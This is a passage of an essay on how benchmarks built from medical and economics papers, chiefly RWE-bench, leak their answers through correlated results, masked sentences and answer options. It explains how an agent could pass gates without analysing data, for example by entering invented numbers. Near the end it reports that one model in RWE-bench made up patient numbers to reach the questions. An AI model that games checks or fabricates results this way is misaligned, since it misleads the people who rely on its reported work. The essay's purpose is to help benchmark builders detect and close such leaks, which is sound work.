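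These calculations assume that subgroups don't truly differ, which seems mostly realistic. In *Sex based subgroup differences in randomized controlled trials*, Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2016) found that significant differences in treatment effect between men and women were only slightly more common than expected by chance.

Authors claim differences between subgroups more often than the evidence justifies. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) covers 207 trials with subgroup analyses. In 64 of them, the authors claimed that the effect on the primary outcome differed between subgroups, but only six of these trials had a significant interaction test.

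White and Elbourne (2005) point out in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* that whether two subgroups differ can also depend on the measure. In the sepsis study, the risk ratio was 0.78 for older patients and 0.69 for younger ones, so the drug appears to work better in younger patients. But it prevented six deaths per hundred older patients and only four per hundred younger ones. Both measures still show that the drug reduced deaths in both groups, and the direction of the effect is most of the answer to a typical gate question.

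There are exceptions. Tanniou and colleagues describe MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol in 3,991 patients with heart failure, which ended early because the drug was clearly effective. The hazard ratio for death was 0.55 in patients outside the United States (interval 0.43 to 0.70) but 1.05 in American patients (0.71 to 1.56). A model given only the American result would probably have concluded that the drug did not reduce mortality. Given both results, it could have calculated a precision-weighted mean of 0.66 (0.53 to 0.81) and answered correctly.

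In CAPRIE, a trial that compared clopidogrel with aspirin, the overall relative reduction in risk was 8.7%. The reductions in three groups of patients were 23.8%, 7.3% and −3.7%. Of these, only the 7.3% would have been a good guide to the size of the overall reduction, though the simple average of all three, 9.1%, is also close.

Exceptions like these may be more common in benchmarks than in papers as a whole. RWE-bench takes its results from abstracts, where space is short and authors have more reason to mention a subgroup if its result is surprising. The numbers for such a subgroup are a poor guide to the main result, but authors will usually describe the subgroup by contrast with the main result, as in the cirrhosis example, so the wording still gives the main result away.

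### When dependence becomes a leak

An agent can exploit the dependence between two results only if it learns something about one before answering a question about the other. For example, the benchmark might reveal the first result or whether the agent answered the first question correctly.

Feedback alone can help a great deal. Suppose an agent has no data and must answer two questions, each with the options "lower", "higher" and "not clearly different". All three options are equally likely to be correct, and the two questions have the same correct option 90% of the time. Without feedback, the agent can expect to get 33% on each question, whatever strategy it uses. With feedback, it can guess on the first question, then choose the same option again if it was right and one of the other two if it was wrong. Its expected score on the second question is then:

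> 1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.475 ≈ 0.62

(The 0.475 is the chance of success after a wrong first guess. The agent is right half the time if the two correct options match, and a quarter of the time if they don't.)

RWE-bench gives this kind of feedback through its gates. Excluding additional results removes many of the closest matches. But tasks average 2.3 gate questions, so many still have at least two primary results, where knowing one helps predict the other.

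Builders can reduce the problem by putting overlapping results behind the same gate, because with separate gates, passing one would give a strong hint about the other. The sample question on albumin asks about death in intensive care and death in hospital together. Another sample in the builders' instructions has a single masked sentence for death in hospital and death within a year, two outcomes that include many of the same deaths.

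Dependence between the correct answers makes the benchmark count much of the same evidence twice, even though it does not raise the expected score on any question for an agent that gets no feedback and sees no other results. In the example with two questions, an agent that picks the same option for both still averages 33%, but it gets both right 30% of the time, compared with 11% if the correct options were unrelated. This matters for RWE-bench's success rate, which requires every scored answer in a task to be correct. The 366 gate questions also provide less information about an agent than 366 unrelated questions would, so the margins of error should be wider.

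Designers of human exams have studied this problem for decades. Many of their statistical models assume local independence, which means that once you know a test-taker's ability, the answer to one question tells you nothing more about the answer to another. For two questions and an ability θ:

> P(both correct | θ) = P(first correct | θ) × P(second correct | θ)

Able students tend to get both questions right, but the formula already accounts for that through θ. Local item dependence is any connection that remains. It often occurs when several questions refer to the same reading passage, or when one calculation needs the answer to an earlier one. Ignoring it makes the test look more precise than it is. To detect it, the designers can subtract each test-taker's expected score on a question from the actual score and check whether the differences for two questions are correlated. They can then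 drop one of the questions, or group them into a "testlet" and score the group as a unit.

The questions in an RWE-bench task have a lot of local dependence by design. Li and colleagues call them "interdependent", and the success rate counts each paper as one unit, much like a testlet. Most of this dependence is probably legitimate, because all the answers in a task rest on the same selection of patients.

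A correlation between two questions therefore can't show that one leaks the answer to the other. Running the same agent with and without the first question would be more informative. If its score on the second question drops when the first is missing, the agent was probably using the first as a hint.

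## Can a language model tell primary results from additional ones?

Excluding additional results only prevents leaks if someone can tell which results are additional. In RWE-bench, a language model sorts the results using only the abstract, and people check its work. Models seem to do this well when authors have clearly labelled their outcomes. Many papers, especially observational ones, lack such labels, and it is often unclear which of their results should count as primary.

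Li and colleagues give the model little guidance on which results are primary. Their definition of primary results mentions effect sizes, confidence intervals and p-values, but subgroup and sensitivity analyses have these too. Li and colleagues don't instruct the model to look for the outcome that a paper's authors call primary, or explain what to do if there isn't one.

### Five possible criteria

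The strictest criterion for a primary result is that the researchers named its outcome as primary in a public registry before the study began, so the results couldn't influence the choice. ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, requires them to enter each planned outcome under "Primary", "Secondary" or "Other". But registration rules mainly cover clinical trials, and researchers who analyse existing hospital records often don't register their studies. Registry entries can also be ambiguous. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) note in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* that investigators sometimes enter several time points in one field, which can make it unclear whether they are all equally important.

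A paper may also contain a sentence such as "The primary outcome was 28-day mortality." This sentence is easy to find, but the authors may have written it after seeing the results. It also doesn't identify the specific result a benchmark needs, because one outcome can have a crude estimate, an adjusted estimate and several sensitivity analyses.

If a paper doesn't say which result is primary, a language model can use the title, which usually names an exposure and an outcome. But a title like "Risk factors for death in sepsis" names only the outcome. The model can always fall back on the first result in the abstract, but that may be the number of patients or the finding the authors liked best.

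Economists often identify the primary result by the authors' preferred specification. A specification is one way of estimating an effect, with a particular sample, statistical model and set of control variables. Economics papers tend to report estimates from many specifications for the same effect and present one as the main estimate. This criterion separates the main estimate from the sensitivity analyses, but it doesn't help to decide which of two outcomes is primary.

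In the invented sepsis study, any of these criteria would select the risk ratio of 0.75. They are more likely to select different results if a study has several outcomes or if its main result disappointed the authors.

### Switched outcomes and spin

Outcome switching occurs when a paper leaves out a planned outcome, adds a new one, or swaps the primary and secondary outcomes. It is one form of spin, the distorted presentation of results, usually to the authors' benefit. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field.

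Outcomes often change even in the registry. Ying and colleagues took 150 trials and compared the versions registered before the start date with the latest versions, which included results. Of the 1,032 outcomes registered in advance, 19.7% were missing from the latest version, and 34.2% of the 1,260 outcomes in the latest version were new. Some of these changes were probably harmless, since researchers may revise a plan before they have seen much data.

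*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) shows how an abstract can mislead a model about the main result. The study used 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had failed on their primary end point (the trial's main outcome). OpenAI's o1 model classified each trial as a success or a failure, and was right 97% of the time when given the title and full abstract, and 92% when given only the conclusions.

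o1 classified ten failed trials as successful when given only the conclusions, but not when given the full abstract. Six of these conclusions didn't mention the primary end point, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary end points without saying which was which. In the other two, o1 apparently misidentified the control treatment as the new one. The authors also checked ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly, and only one had a conclusion that left out the overall result for the primary end point.

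RWE-bench uses the whole abstract, which avoids some of these problems. But if the abstract omits a disappointing primary result, the model has only secondary results to sort and may well label one of them primary. A reviewer who compares the model's output with the abstract won't notice the error.

An unregistered observational study may have no public record of its original plan, in which case a benchmark builder has to accept the authors' choice of main result. This is reasonable if the aim is to score agreement with the paper, but it probably fills the benchmark with significant findings. A model could then score well by guessing "significant" without analysing anything.

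### The albumin example

The criteria can conflict, as in the albumin study that RWE-bench's extraction instructions use as a worked example. Zhou and colleagues name 28-day mortality as their primary outcome, but Li and colleagues label the 3.39 extra days of survival as primary and the sentence on length of stay and 28-day mortality (12.5% with albumin, 16.4% with crystalloids alone) as additional.

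| Criterion | What it selects |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome the authors call primary | 28-day mortality |
| Title | Survival |
| First comparison in the abstract's results | 3.39 extra days of survival |
| Authors' preferred analysis | Extra days of survival, in matched patients |

The best defence of these labels is that survival time and mortality measure the same outcome. If S(t) is the share of patients still alive on day t, then:

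> 28-day mortality = 1 − S(28)
>
> average survival over 28 days = area under S(t) from day 0 to day 28

Survival time and the death rate come from the same curve. Zhou and colleagues evidently saw survival time as their measure of the primary outcome, because their table of primary and secondary outcomes includes average survival over 28 days but no death rates.

The mortality comparison is also weaker evidence because it includes all patients without adjustment, and the albumin group was sicker at the start. For example, 85% of them needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, against 51% of the others. The authors therefore matched each albumin patient with a similar patient from the other group, which raised the survival gain from 1.73 to 3.23 days. (The abstract gives 3.39 instead of the full text's 3.23, without an explanation.) After matching, average survival in the crystalloids group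 was 22.20 days out of 28, which implies a mortality of at least 20.7%, so the 16.4% in the abstract can't describe the matched patients.

However, two groups can have the same mortality but different average survival. If 20% of patients die in each group, with all deaths on day 3 in one and on day 25 in the other, average survival is 23.0 days in the first group and 27.4 in the second.

The defence also relies on information that the sorting model doesn't have. The abstract mentions matching for the survival gain but doesn't state that the death rates are crude. If survival time counts as primary because it measures the same outcome as mortality, mortality should arguably count as primary too.

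The example causes trouble partly because it breaks one of the builders' own rules. The model is supposed to split a sentence that reports different outcomes, but the example keeps length of stay, a secondary outcome, in the same entry as mortality, so one label has to cover both. If the example had split them, length of stay would clearly be additional, and mortality would need its own label.

The consequences for leakage depend on how one reads the study:

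- If only the survival gain is primary, the example is right to exclude mortality. An agent that knew mortality was lower with albumin could be almost certain that survival was longer.
- If only mortality is primary, the example drops the main result and keeps a close relative. Nothing leaks between the two, but the benchmark never asks about the death rates.
- If both are primary, both stay in the benchmark with a gate question each, and passing one gate gives away the answer to the other.

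To prevent leakage, keeping only one of the two results matters more than which one is called primary. A sorter that carefully followed the authors' label and kept every result about death or survival would create a leak that the example avoids.

This study can't leak anything in RWE-bench, because it used version 0.4 of MIMIC-IV and the benchmark only accepts version 2.2. But the example could easily lead the model to treat the first comparison in an abstract as primary and everything after it as additional. Examples do affect this kind of work. Ying and colleagues found that their models did worse without the full examples in the instructions.

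### An ordered rule

*BioStudyBench* has a much more explicit procedure. Its builders have a language model choose one headline claim per paper, using the first of these rules that applies:

1. Take the outcome that the authors label "primary", or the first one listed if there are several.
2. Otherwise, take the exposure and outcome in the title.
3. Otherwise, take the first result in the abstract that relates an exposure to an outcome, skipping descriptions of the sample such as the average age.

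The model also gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, which it must cap at 0.6 if it had to use the third rule. The cap is a sensible warning, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of such choices are correct. Lin and Yeh (2026) use similar scores in *meta-pipe*, a system for automating reviews of medical studies. They call their scores uncalibrated and use them only to decide what people should check. They also list misidentified primary end points among the system's errors, but don't measure how often this happens.

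Whichever rule applies, the headline claim must never be a subgroup, secondary, sensitivity or crude result. The model also must not choose a claim because it is significant. Otherwise, it might skip a null result for a more interesting one, and the benchmark would repeat the authors' spin or add new spin.

Some papers don't have a single main question. A paper gets a low suitability score if it has many exposures or outcomes and no labelled primary one, or if it is descriptive and has several aims. The builders instruct the model never to pick one rate from such a paper and call it primary. This loses some usable studies but avoids many cases where two careful readers would disagree.

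For the albumin study, the first rule selects 28-day mortality, and the ban on crude results excludes the comparison of 12.5% with 16.4%. That leaves the survival gain. This is the same choice as in RWE-bench's example, but the rules give a reason for it that a model could apply to other papers. The model would still have to work out that the death rates are crude, which is hard to do from this abstract.

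### The preferred specification in economics

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *EconCausal*, which has 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a treatment, an outcome, a description of the context and the direction of the effect in the paper's preferred specification. *EconCausal* has about four findings per paper, so it doesn't try to identify a single primary result.

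GPT-5 mini extracted the findings from each paper three times, and the builders kept those found in at least two of the three runs. Three other models then scored each finding from 0 to 3 on six criteria. One criterion was whether the finding is a main claim of the paper, which its authors emphasise in places like the abstract or the conclusion. A finding needed an average of at least 2 on every criterion and a total of at least 15 out of 18. This removed 27.3% of the candidates.

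Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, rated 206 findings from the stage before this filter was applied. Their ratings were lowest for "main claim", on which 90.8% of findings scored at least 2, compared with 97.6% for the sign of the effect and 99.5% for the direction of causation. The models were better at extracting a finding correctly than at judging whether it was central to the paper.

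The filter helped only a little. The professors approved 83.5% of all 206 findings and 86.6% of those the filter kept, so they also approved about 36 of the 49 it removed. Approval covered all six criteria, so these figures don't directly measure how well models separate primary results from additional ones, but they suggest that adding more models as judges doesn't solve the problem.

In EconCausal, the correct answer may be "Mixed" if an effect differs between subgroups. The critics were told to accept this label only when the authors' headline results truly differ. But the model being tested gets a looser definition, under which an effect is mixed if it "varies across subgroups or specifications". A model that knows about a minor subgroup difference could therefore answer "Mixed" and be marked wrong.

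### Measured accuracy

Ying and colleagues report the best figures for outcome priority. Their system found every outcome whose priority had changed between two versions of a registration, for example from primary to secondary, and correctly classed 99.2% of the rest as unchanged. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

But these models didn't have to judge which outcome was primary, because the investigators had already put each one under a fixed heading. The difficult part was recognising the same outcome in two versions with different wording, and the system matched 821 of 829 pairs correctly. After that, it only had to compare the headings. (The people who checked the results could also see one model's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree.)

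An abstract has no such headings. It may name the primary outcome in the methods and report the result three sentences later under another name, with the details only in the full text. Ying and colleagues expect journal articles to be harder for this reason.

Ajdovec and colleagues tested a task closer to the problem with abstracts. Their models received a trial's primary outcome and an outcome the paper reported, and had to decide whether the two matched. This can require medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" counts as a match for "log HbA1c", a blood sugar measurement. But "systolic BP" doesn't match "blood pressure", because systolic pressure is only one part of blood pressure.

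The best combination of three small open models was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs. Only 21.4% of the pairs matched, so always answering "different" would have scored 79%. The combination missed about a fifth of the true matches, and about a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and are now well out of date, so a current model would probably do much better.

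The 97% that Koechli and colleagues found for o1 is encouraging, but their trials were unusually easy to sort. All came from seven major journals, and each had two treatment groups and only one primary end point. A model could also reach the right verdict from the wrong end point, because a trial that succeeds on its primary end point often does well on others too.

*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly 85% accuracy when models checked 139 trial abstracts against a reporting checklist. That figure is an average over many criteria, so it doesn't show how well the models recognised primary outcomes.

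All four medical studies used clinical trials, where authors usually name a primary outcome. RWE-bench consists entirely of observational studies, so its sorting is probably less accurate than these figures suggest. To test this, two people could independently label the results in a hundred of its abstracts. Their agreement with each other would show how well defined the task is, which is needed to interpret the model's agreement with them.

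### Two kinds of error

If the model labels an additional result as primary, the result stays in the benchmark and can leak. The cirrhosis question in RWE-bench's instructions is an example, since it asks about a subgroup and hints at the answer for all patients. Even a low error rate would affect a fair number of tasks. Suppose each of the 162 abstracts contained two additional results and the model mistook 5% of them for primary ones. If nobody corrected these errors, about 16 tasks would contain at least one:

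> 162 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 16

If the model labels a primary result as additional, the benchmark loses a finding. This doesn't create a leak, but the remaining questions may be about something less important, such as length of stay instead of mortality. If the model had wrongly excluded 5% of the primary results, RWE-bench would have kept 366 gate questions out of about 385. The 19 lost questions would probably not be a random sample, because a model that relies on position and emphasis will tend to drop results that the authors mention late or play down, and many of these will be null findings.

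Reviewers are more likely to notice a wrongly included result than a missing one, because they see the included result as a question but have to go back to the abstract to find the missing one.

If leakage is the main concern, a benchmark builder should exclude results that are hard to classify as primary or additional, as long as another result from the same paper remains. When a benchmark keeps only one headline claim per paper, as BioStudyBench's screening does, mistaking an additional result for the primary one can't make one claim leak another, but it can make the benchmark test the wrong finding.

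## How do question stems and answer options reveal the answer?

A question can contain its own answer even when a benchmark uses only one correctly chosen result per paper, so that no other question about the paper can leak it. The sample masked sentences and gate questions in RWE-bench's instructions show how this can happen.

### Masked sentences that keep the conclusion

The masked sentence about albumin keeps "P <" before its last blank, as well as the words "increased survival". Researchers normally write "P < 0.001" or "P < 0.05" for a significant result and give an exact value otherwise, so "P <" shows that the difference was significant. RWE-bench doesn't score the number of days, so any p-value below 0.05 is enough for a correct answer.

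Another sample sentence reveals more of the answer by calling a frailty index above 0.45, calculated from laboratory tests, "an independent risk factor" for death in hospital and death within a year. A risk factor has a ratio above 1, and authors rarely call it independent unless the adjusted confidence interval excludes 1. An agent could enter the same invented numbers for both outcomes, such as a ratio of 2.0, an interval from 1.5 to 2.7 and a p-value of 0.01. All four scored answers would be correct, although the paper's ratios are 3.22 and 2.15.

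Neutral wording would prevent most of this leakage. If the stem were "The difference in average survival was ___ days (95% confidence interval ___ to ___, p-value ___)", the agent would have to supply the sign of the difference as well as its size.

Judging by their scores, agents mostly didn't copy their answers from the masked sentences. The best agent got 71.2% of gate questions right, but only 60.3% of its effects agreed with the paper's. If it had copied the conclusion from each masked sentence, it would have got nearly every effect right once it had passed a gate, and the two scores would be close. Skipped blanks don't explain the gap, because the agent answered all the questions it could see in 99.4% of tasks. It probably reported what it had calculated, even when the masked sentence pointed to a different answer.

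This is only an inference, because both scores are averages over tasks, some tasks have no ratio to score, and one failed gate can block several ratios. Some masked sentences may also be worded neutrally. Even if these agents did not use the shortcut, another agent could use it on the same items.

### A cut-off in the stem

The sample gate question about low albumin in the blood follows the builders' rules, but its stem still contains hints. It specifies an albumin level below 30 g/l and mentions multivariable logistic regression, which estimates how a variable relates to a yes-or-no outcome while adjusting for other variables.

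The cut-off is one hint. Analysts can divide patients at many albumin levels, and if they try several, they will be tempted to report the one that best separates the patients who died from those who survived. The choice of variable is another hint. A regression like this usually includes many variables, and an abstract only has room for the interesting ones, so a question about albumin suggests an association with death. Neither hint is conclusive, because some cut-offs are standard clinical thresholds and abstracts do report null results, such as the one for patients with cirrhosis.

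A model with medical knowledge can reject "lower risks of both". It can probably also reject a lower risk of dying in intensive care but a higher risk of dying in hospital, because anyone who dies in intensive care also dies in hospital. The remaining options are a higher risk of both and no independent correlation, and the hints in the stem suggest a higher risk.

Deleting the cut-off would not solve the problem, because the agent needs it to identify which patients to compare. It might be better to ask about several variables from the same regression, including some that had no association with mortality. The builder would need the full text, since abstracts usually leave out the unassociated ones.

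### Cues in the options

Options can also leak the answer by differing from each other in ways unrelated to the question. In the simplest case, one option doesn't fit with the rest. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a science item with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was the correct answer to the hidden question, which asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

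Two options that contradict each other can narrow the choice, because question writers often make a distractor by reversing the correct answer. Suppose the item about the invented sepsis drug had the options "lower mortality", "higher mortality", "fewer infections" and "a shorter stay in hospital". A test-taker who guesses between the first two will do better than one who guesses among all four. RWE-bench's serum albumin item mostly avoids this. Its mixed option agrees with "lower risks of both" about intensive care and with "higher risks of both" about the hospital, so the wording doesn't favour either.

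Length and detail commonly reveal the answer in questions written by models. For *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, Ermilov (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 505 four-option questions from textbooks and course materials. The correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of them, compared with 25% expected by chance. Writers have to add qualifications to make a statement true, whereas a false statement can be short. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones.

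Ermilov's instructions had partly caused the problem. He had told the model to balance the lengths of the options, but the correct option was the longest in two of the three examples. He then lengthened 136 distractors, added "may" to 13, and replaced "always" with words like "invariably" and "necessarily". The correct answer was still the longest option in 43.2% of questions, and the replacements for "always" still appeared only in distractors.

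RWE-bench's samples contain a similar hedge. In one item, the correct answer is a null result worded as "no clear association". In another, a null result is a distractor, worded as "no independent correlation". The word "clear" makes the first statement easier to defend. Two items are too few to establish a pattern, but such words would be easy to count across all 366 gate questions.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text treat a long option as a sign of correctness. When the options are hard to tell apart, the models often give length more weight than the picture. This bias raises scores if the correct answer is usually the longest option and lowers them if it is usually short.

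Distractors can also be too obscure. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a guesser might choose Paris because it comes up more often. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested this on exam questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science. For each question, they searched Wikipedia for passages related to the options, without using the stem, and counted how many passages resembled each option. Always choosing the option with the most passages beat random guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points.

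Models then wrote new distractors for the same questions. With distractors from three Qwen models, the result ranged from 0.5 points below guessing to 14.0 above. With distractors from Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, it ranged from 5.6 below to 1.2 above. The strength of this cue therefore depends on which model writes the distractors. Tools such as *BenchMarker* (2026) can search for many of these flaws automatically.

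### Keys from a paper, distractors from a model

In a benchmark made from papers, the correct answer is a finding that researchers obtained from data and worded with care, while a language model makes up the distractors. Even if the model rewrites the correct answer, technical terms, qualifications or an unexpected detail from the paper may remain.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as the worst known case of options that reveal the answer. People wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, and models can answer an unusually high share of items from the options alone. The paper advises benchmark builders to produce all the options in the same way, from the same source.

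Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well the options alone reveal the answer. They trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on held-out items. On MMLU, which includes questions from human exams, it scored 39%, against 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro expanded this benchmark to ten options per item, with extra wrong options from GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing should give 10% there, but the trained model scored 41%.

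Options can still reveal the answer when one author writes the questions and all the options. In an imitation of MMLU made with a tool called YourBench, a language model wrote both from documents, and the trained model scored 61%. A likely reason is that the language model could take the correct answer from the document but had to invent the wrong ones.

Current models may be better at noticing such differences. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified all the fully human texts in a sample and 96.5% of the fully AI-written ones. But the texts in the full collection averaged 751 words, and an answer option may have ten, so these results show that a copied key could stand out, but not that it does.

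There is also evidence that model-written distractors can be good. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), which tests models on nonverbal social reasoning, has items with one distractor written by a human expert and two by a Qwen model. When models answered wrongly, they chose the human-written distractor 22.1% of the time and each model-written one about 39% of the time, compared with a third each under an even split. However, these figures cover only wrong answers. Models that fail an item may often choose a distractor that is still easy to reject for the models that solve it.

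RWE-bench's sample gate question mostly avoids revealing the answer through its wording. The correct option, "higher risks of both ICU and hospital mortalities", closely follows the paper's conclusion, but one distractor is the same phrase with "lower" in place of "higher". If all the options share a template, taking the correct one's wording from the paper hardly helps a model identify it.

### An exam for judges

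The most detailed study of answer options that reveal the answer is Ovcharov (2026), *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*. It uses 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for prospective appeal-court judges, which the state commission that runs the exam had published with official answers. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor says "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the correct answer without reading the question.

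Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders per item. It was right 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The successes were concentrated in certain items. It got 1,419 items right in all eight orders, while the expected number for pure guessing is:

> 11,990 × 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.2

Simple cues didn't explain this. Always choosing the longest option scored 27.8%. A search of 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the options' wording found the answer to only 12.8% of items, because it often matched several options or none. Haiku seems to have chosen options that sounded like real law.

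Deleting the items that leak the answer to one model can leave items that leak it to another. Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128 items. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on these, so the set was clean by this measure, but GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5%.

A score above 25% doesn't always mean that a model has used the content of the options. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A for 92% of items, and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would score from its preference for certain positions alone. If q is the share of a model's answers at each position and k is the share of keys there, then:

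> score from position habit = q_A k_A + q_B k_B + q_C k_C + q_D k_D

The excess over this score is what the model gained from the options' content. These are some of the results on the filtered items:

| Model | Score without the question | Score from position habit | Excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
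| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The other 13 models had an excess of at most 3.1 points. The same options on the legal items therefore gave GPT-5.6 a large advantage and most other models almost none. This undermines Ermilov's argument that the cues remaining in his petroleum benchmark should help all models equally and so leave comparisons between them intact.

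Ovcharov also moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn on 400 items. If a model ignores the content, its four accuracies are the rates at which it picks each position, so they must add up to 100%. GPT-5.6's added up to 201% and Sonnet 4.6's to 143%. Sonnet strongly preferred the last position, scoring 12.2% with the correct answer in first place and 65.0% with it in last place, but it also used the content.

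Memory could also explain the excess, because the exam had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it, which they could hardly do from legal knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the exam. But when the question was removed, they did no better on the items whose distractors they could reproduce than on the others, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the excess.

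### Why the filter did not protect against other models

The filter removed items that Haiku could answer without the question. Many of these leaked to other models too. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without the question. But the filter couldn't detect items whose cues Haiku was unable to use. When shown the question, GPT-5.6 gets 95.8% of the items that passed the filter right, compared with 57.5% for Haiku. It probably knows more law and can recognise correct legal statements that Haiku can't.

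The filter also tends to keep items on which Haiku chooses a wrong option, which is why Haiku's score fell below 25%. This lowers the scores of models with similar preferences too, but to a lesser extent. When shown only the options, ten of the 12 other models made the same choice as Haiku on 42% to 53% of items. GPT-5.6 did so on only 35%, and its score differed less between rejected and filtered items than that of any other model that was actually using the options.

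GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, had a similar problem. Its builders had reduced the score models got when prompted with the options alone, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

A medical benchmark would have the same weakness if its builder filtered the items with one model. A later model with more medical knowledge could recognise plausible findings that the first one missed. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will remain. His result comes from one exam and one filter, so it doesn't show that every filter fails this badly.

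### Replacing the distractors

Ovcharov also tried to repair the items by changing their distractors. The original distractors may leak the answer because they don't sound like real law, so he replaced them with correct answers to other questions, which are real law, matched for legal field, answer type and length. Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 items, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

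A score of 16.8% is no more neutral than 38.6%. It means that the model systematically avoids the key, and anyone who knows this can use it. Ovcharov considers the repaired set as exploitable as the original, but the simplest way to exploit it gains very little. Someone who rejects the model's choice and guesses among the other three options would score:

> (1 − 0.168) / 3 ≈ 27.7%

The pattern behind the low score of 27.7% may be more useful than the score itself. Ovcharov found that choosing replacements for their similarity to the question made the three distractors resemble each other, so the key stood out. A model that learned to choose the odd one out might score much higher. Choosing replacements for their similarity to the key reversed the pattern instead of removing it. A benchmark builder who used real findings from other sepsis papers as distractors could have the same problem.

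He also had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors, which a second model checked. Without seeing the questions, Sonnet scored 38.1% with these distractors and 27.4% with the human-written ones for the same 113 items. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but builders can easily avoid the risk by not using a model from a family they plan to test to write distractors.

Only one set of legal questions in the study showed no leak. On 1,655 questions from LEXam, a benchmark made from Swiss university exams, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the question. Every option refers to numbered statements in the stem, such as "i and iii", so the options mean nothing without it.

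Copying this format for questions about study results would improve the options-only score but not necessarily the test, because the possible findings would move from the options to the stem, where the model could still judge which of them sounded plausible. RWE-bench's gate questions can get most of the benefit with a fixed set of options, such as "lower", "higher" and "not clearly different". These options reveal nothing about a particular study, although a model can still raise its score by guessing "higher" if that is the correct answer to most questions.

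### Is it wrong to answer without the stem?

Some researchers do not regard success without the stem as a flaw. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks of science and academic knowledge, one of them at graduate level. All the models did better than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models wrote for their ARC answers. In some, the models relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but in many they recalled facts, eliminated false statements or inferred the missing question.

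When models tried to reconstruct the question from the answer options on ARC, their guess matched the real question for 83% of the items they answered correctly, but only 9% of those they got wrong. The researchers argue that reconstructing the question takes the kind of knowledge and reasoning the test is meant to measure, so a high options-only score doesn't prove that the items are bad. The models' written explanations may not reflect how they chose their answers, but the explanations passed several consistency checks.

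This argument works for a test of knowledge, but not for a test of data analysis. A model that reads "higher risks of both ICU and hospital mortalities", infers that the question is about a marker of severe illness and chooses that option has reasoned well, but it hasn't analysed any patient data.

A high options-only score also doesn't prove that models ignore the question when they have it. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built 820 questions from common-sense benchmarks that models could often answer from the options alone. The questions came in pairs with the same options but different correct answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain"; one question asks what some particles in the air block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that ignored the question would choose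 the same option both times and get one answer wrong. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to rely on the options alone.

Those models only had to read a short question, which is hardly more work than reading the options. In a benchmark like RWE-bench, finding the answer properly can take dozens of steps and may fail because of a database error. An agent there has more reason to guess from the wording, and at least one model in RWE-bench invented patient numbers to reach the questions.

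## Which checks catch leaking questions, and what do they miss?

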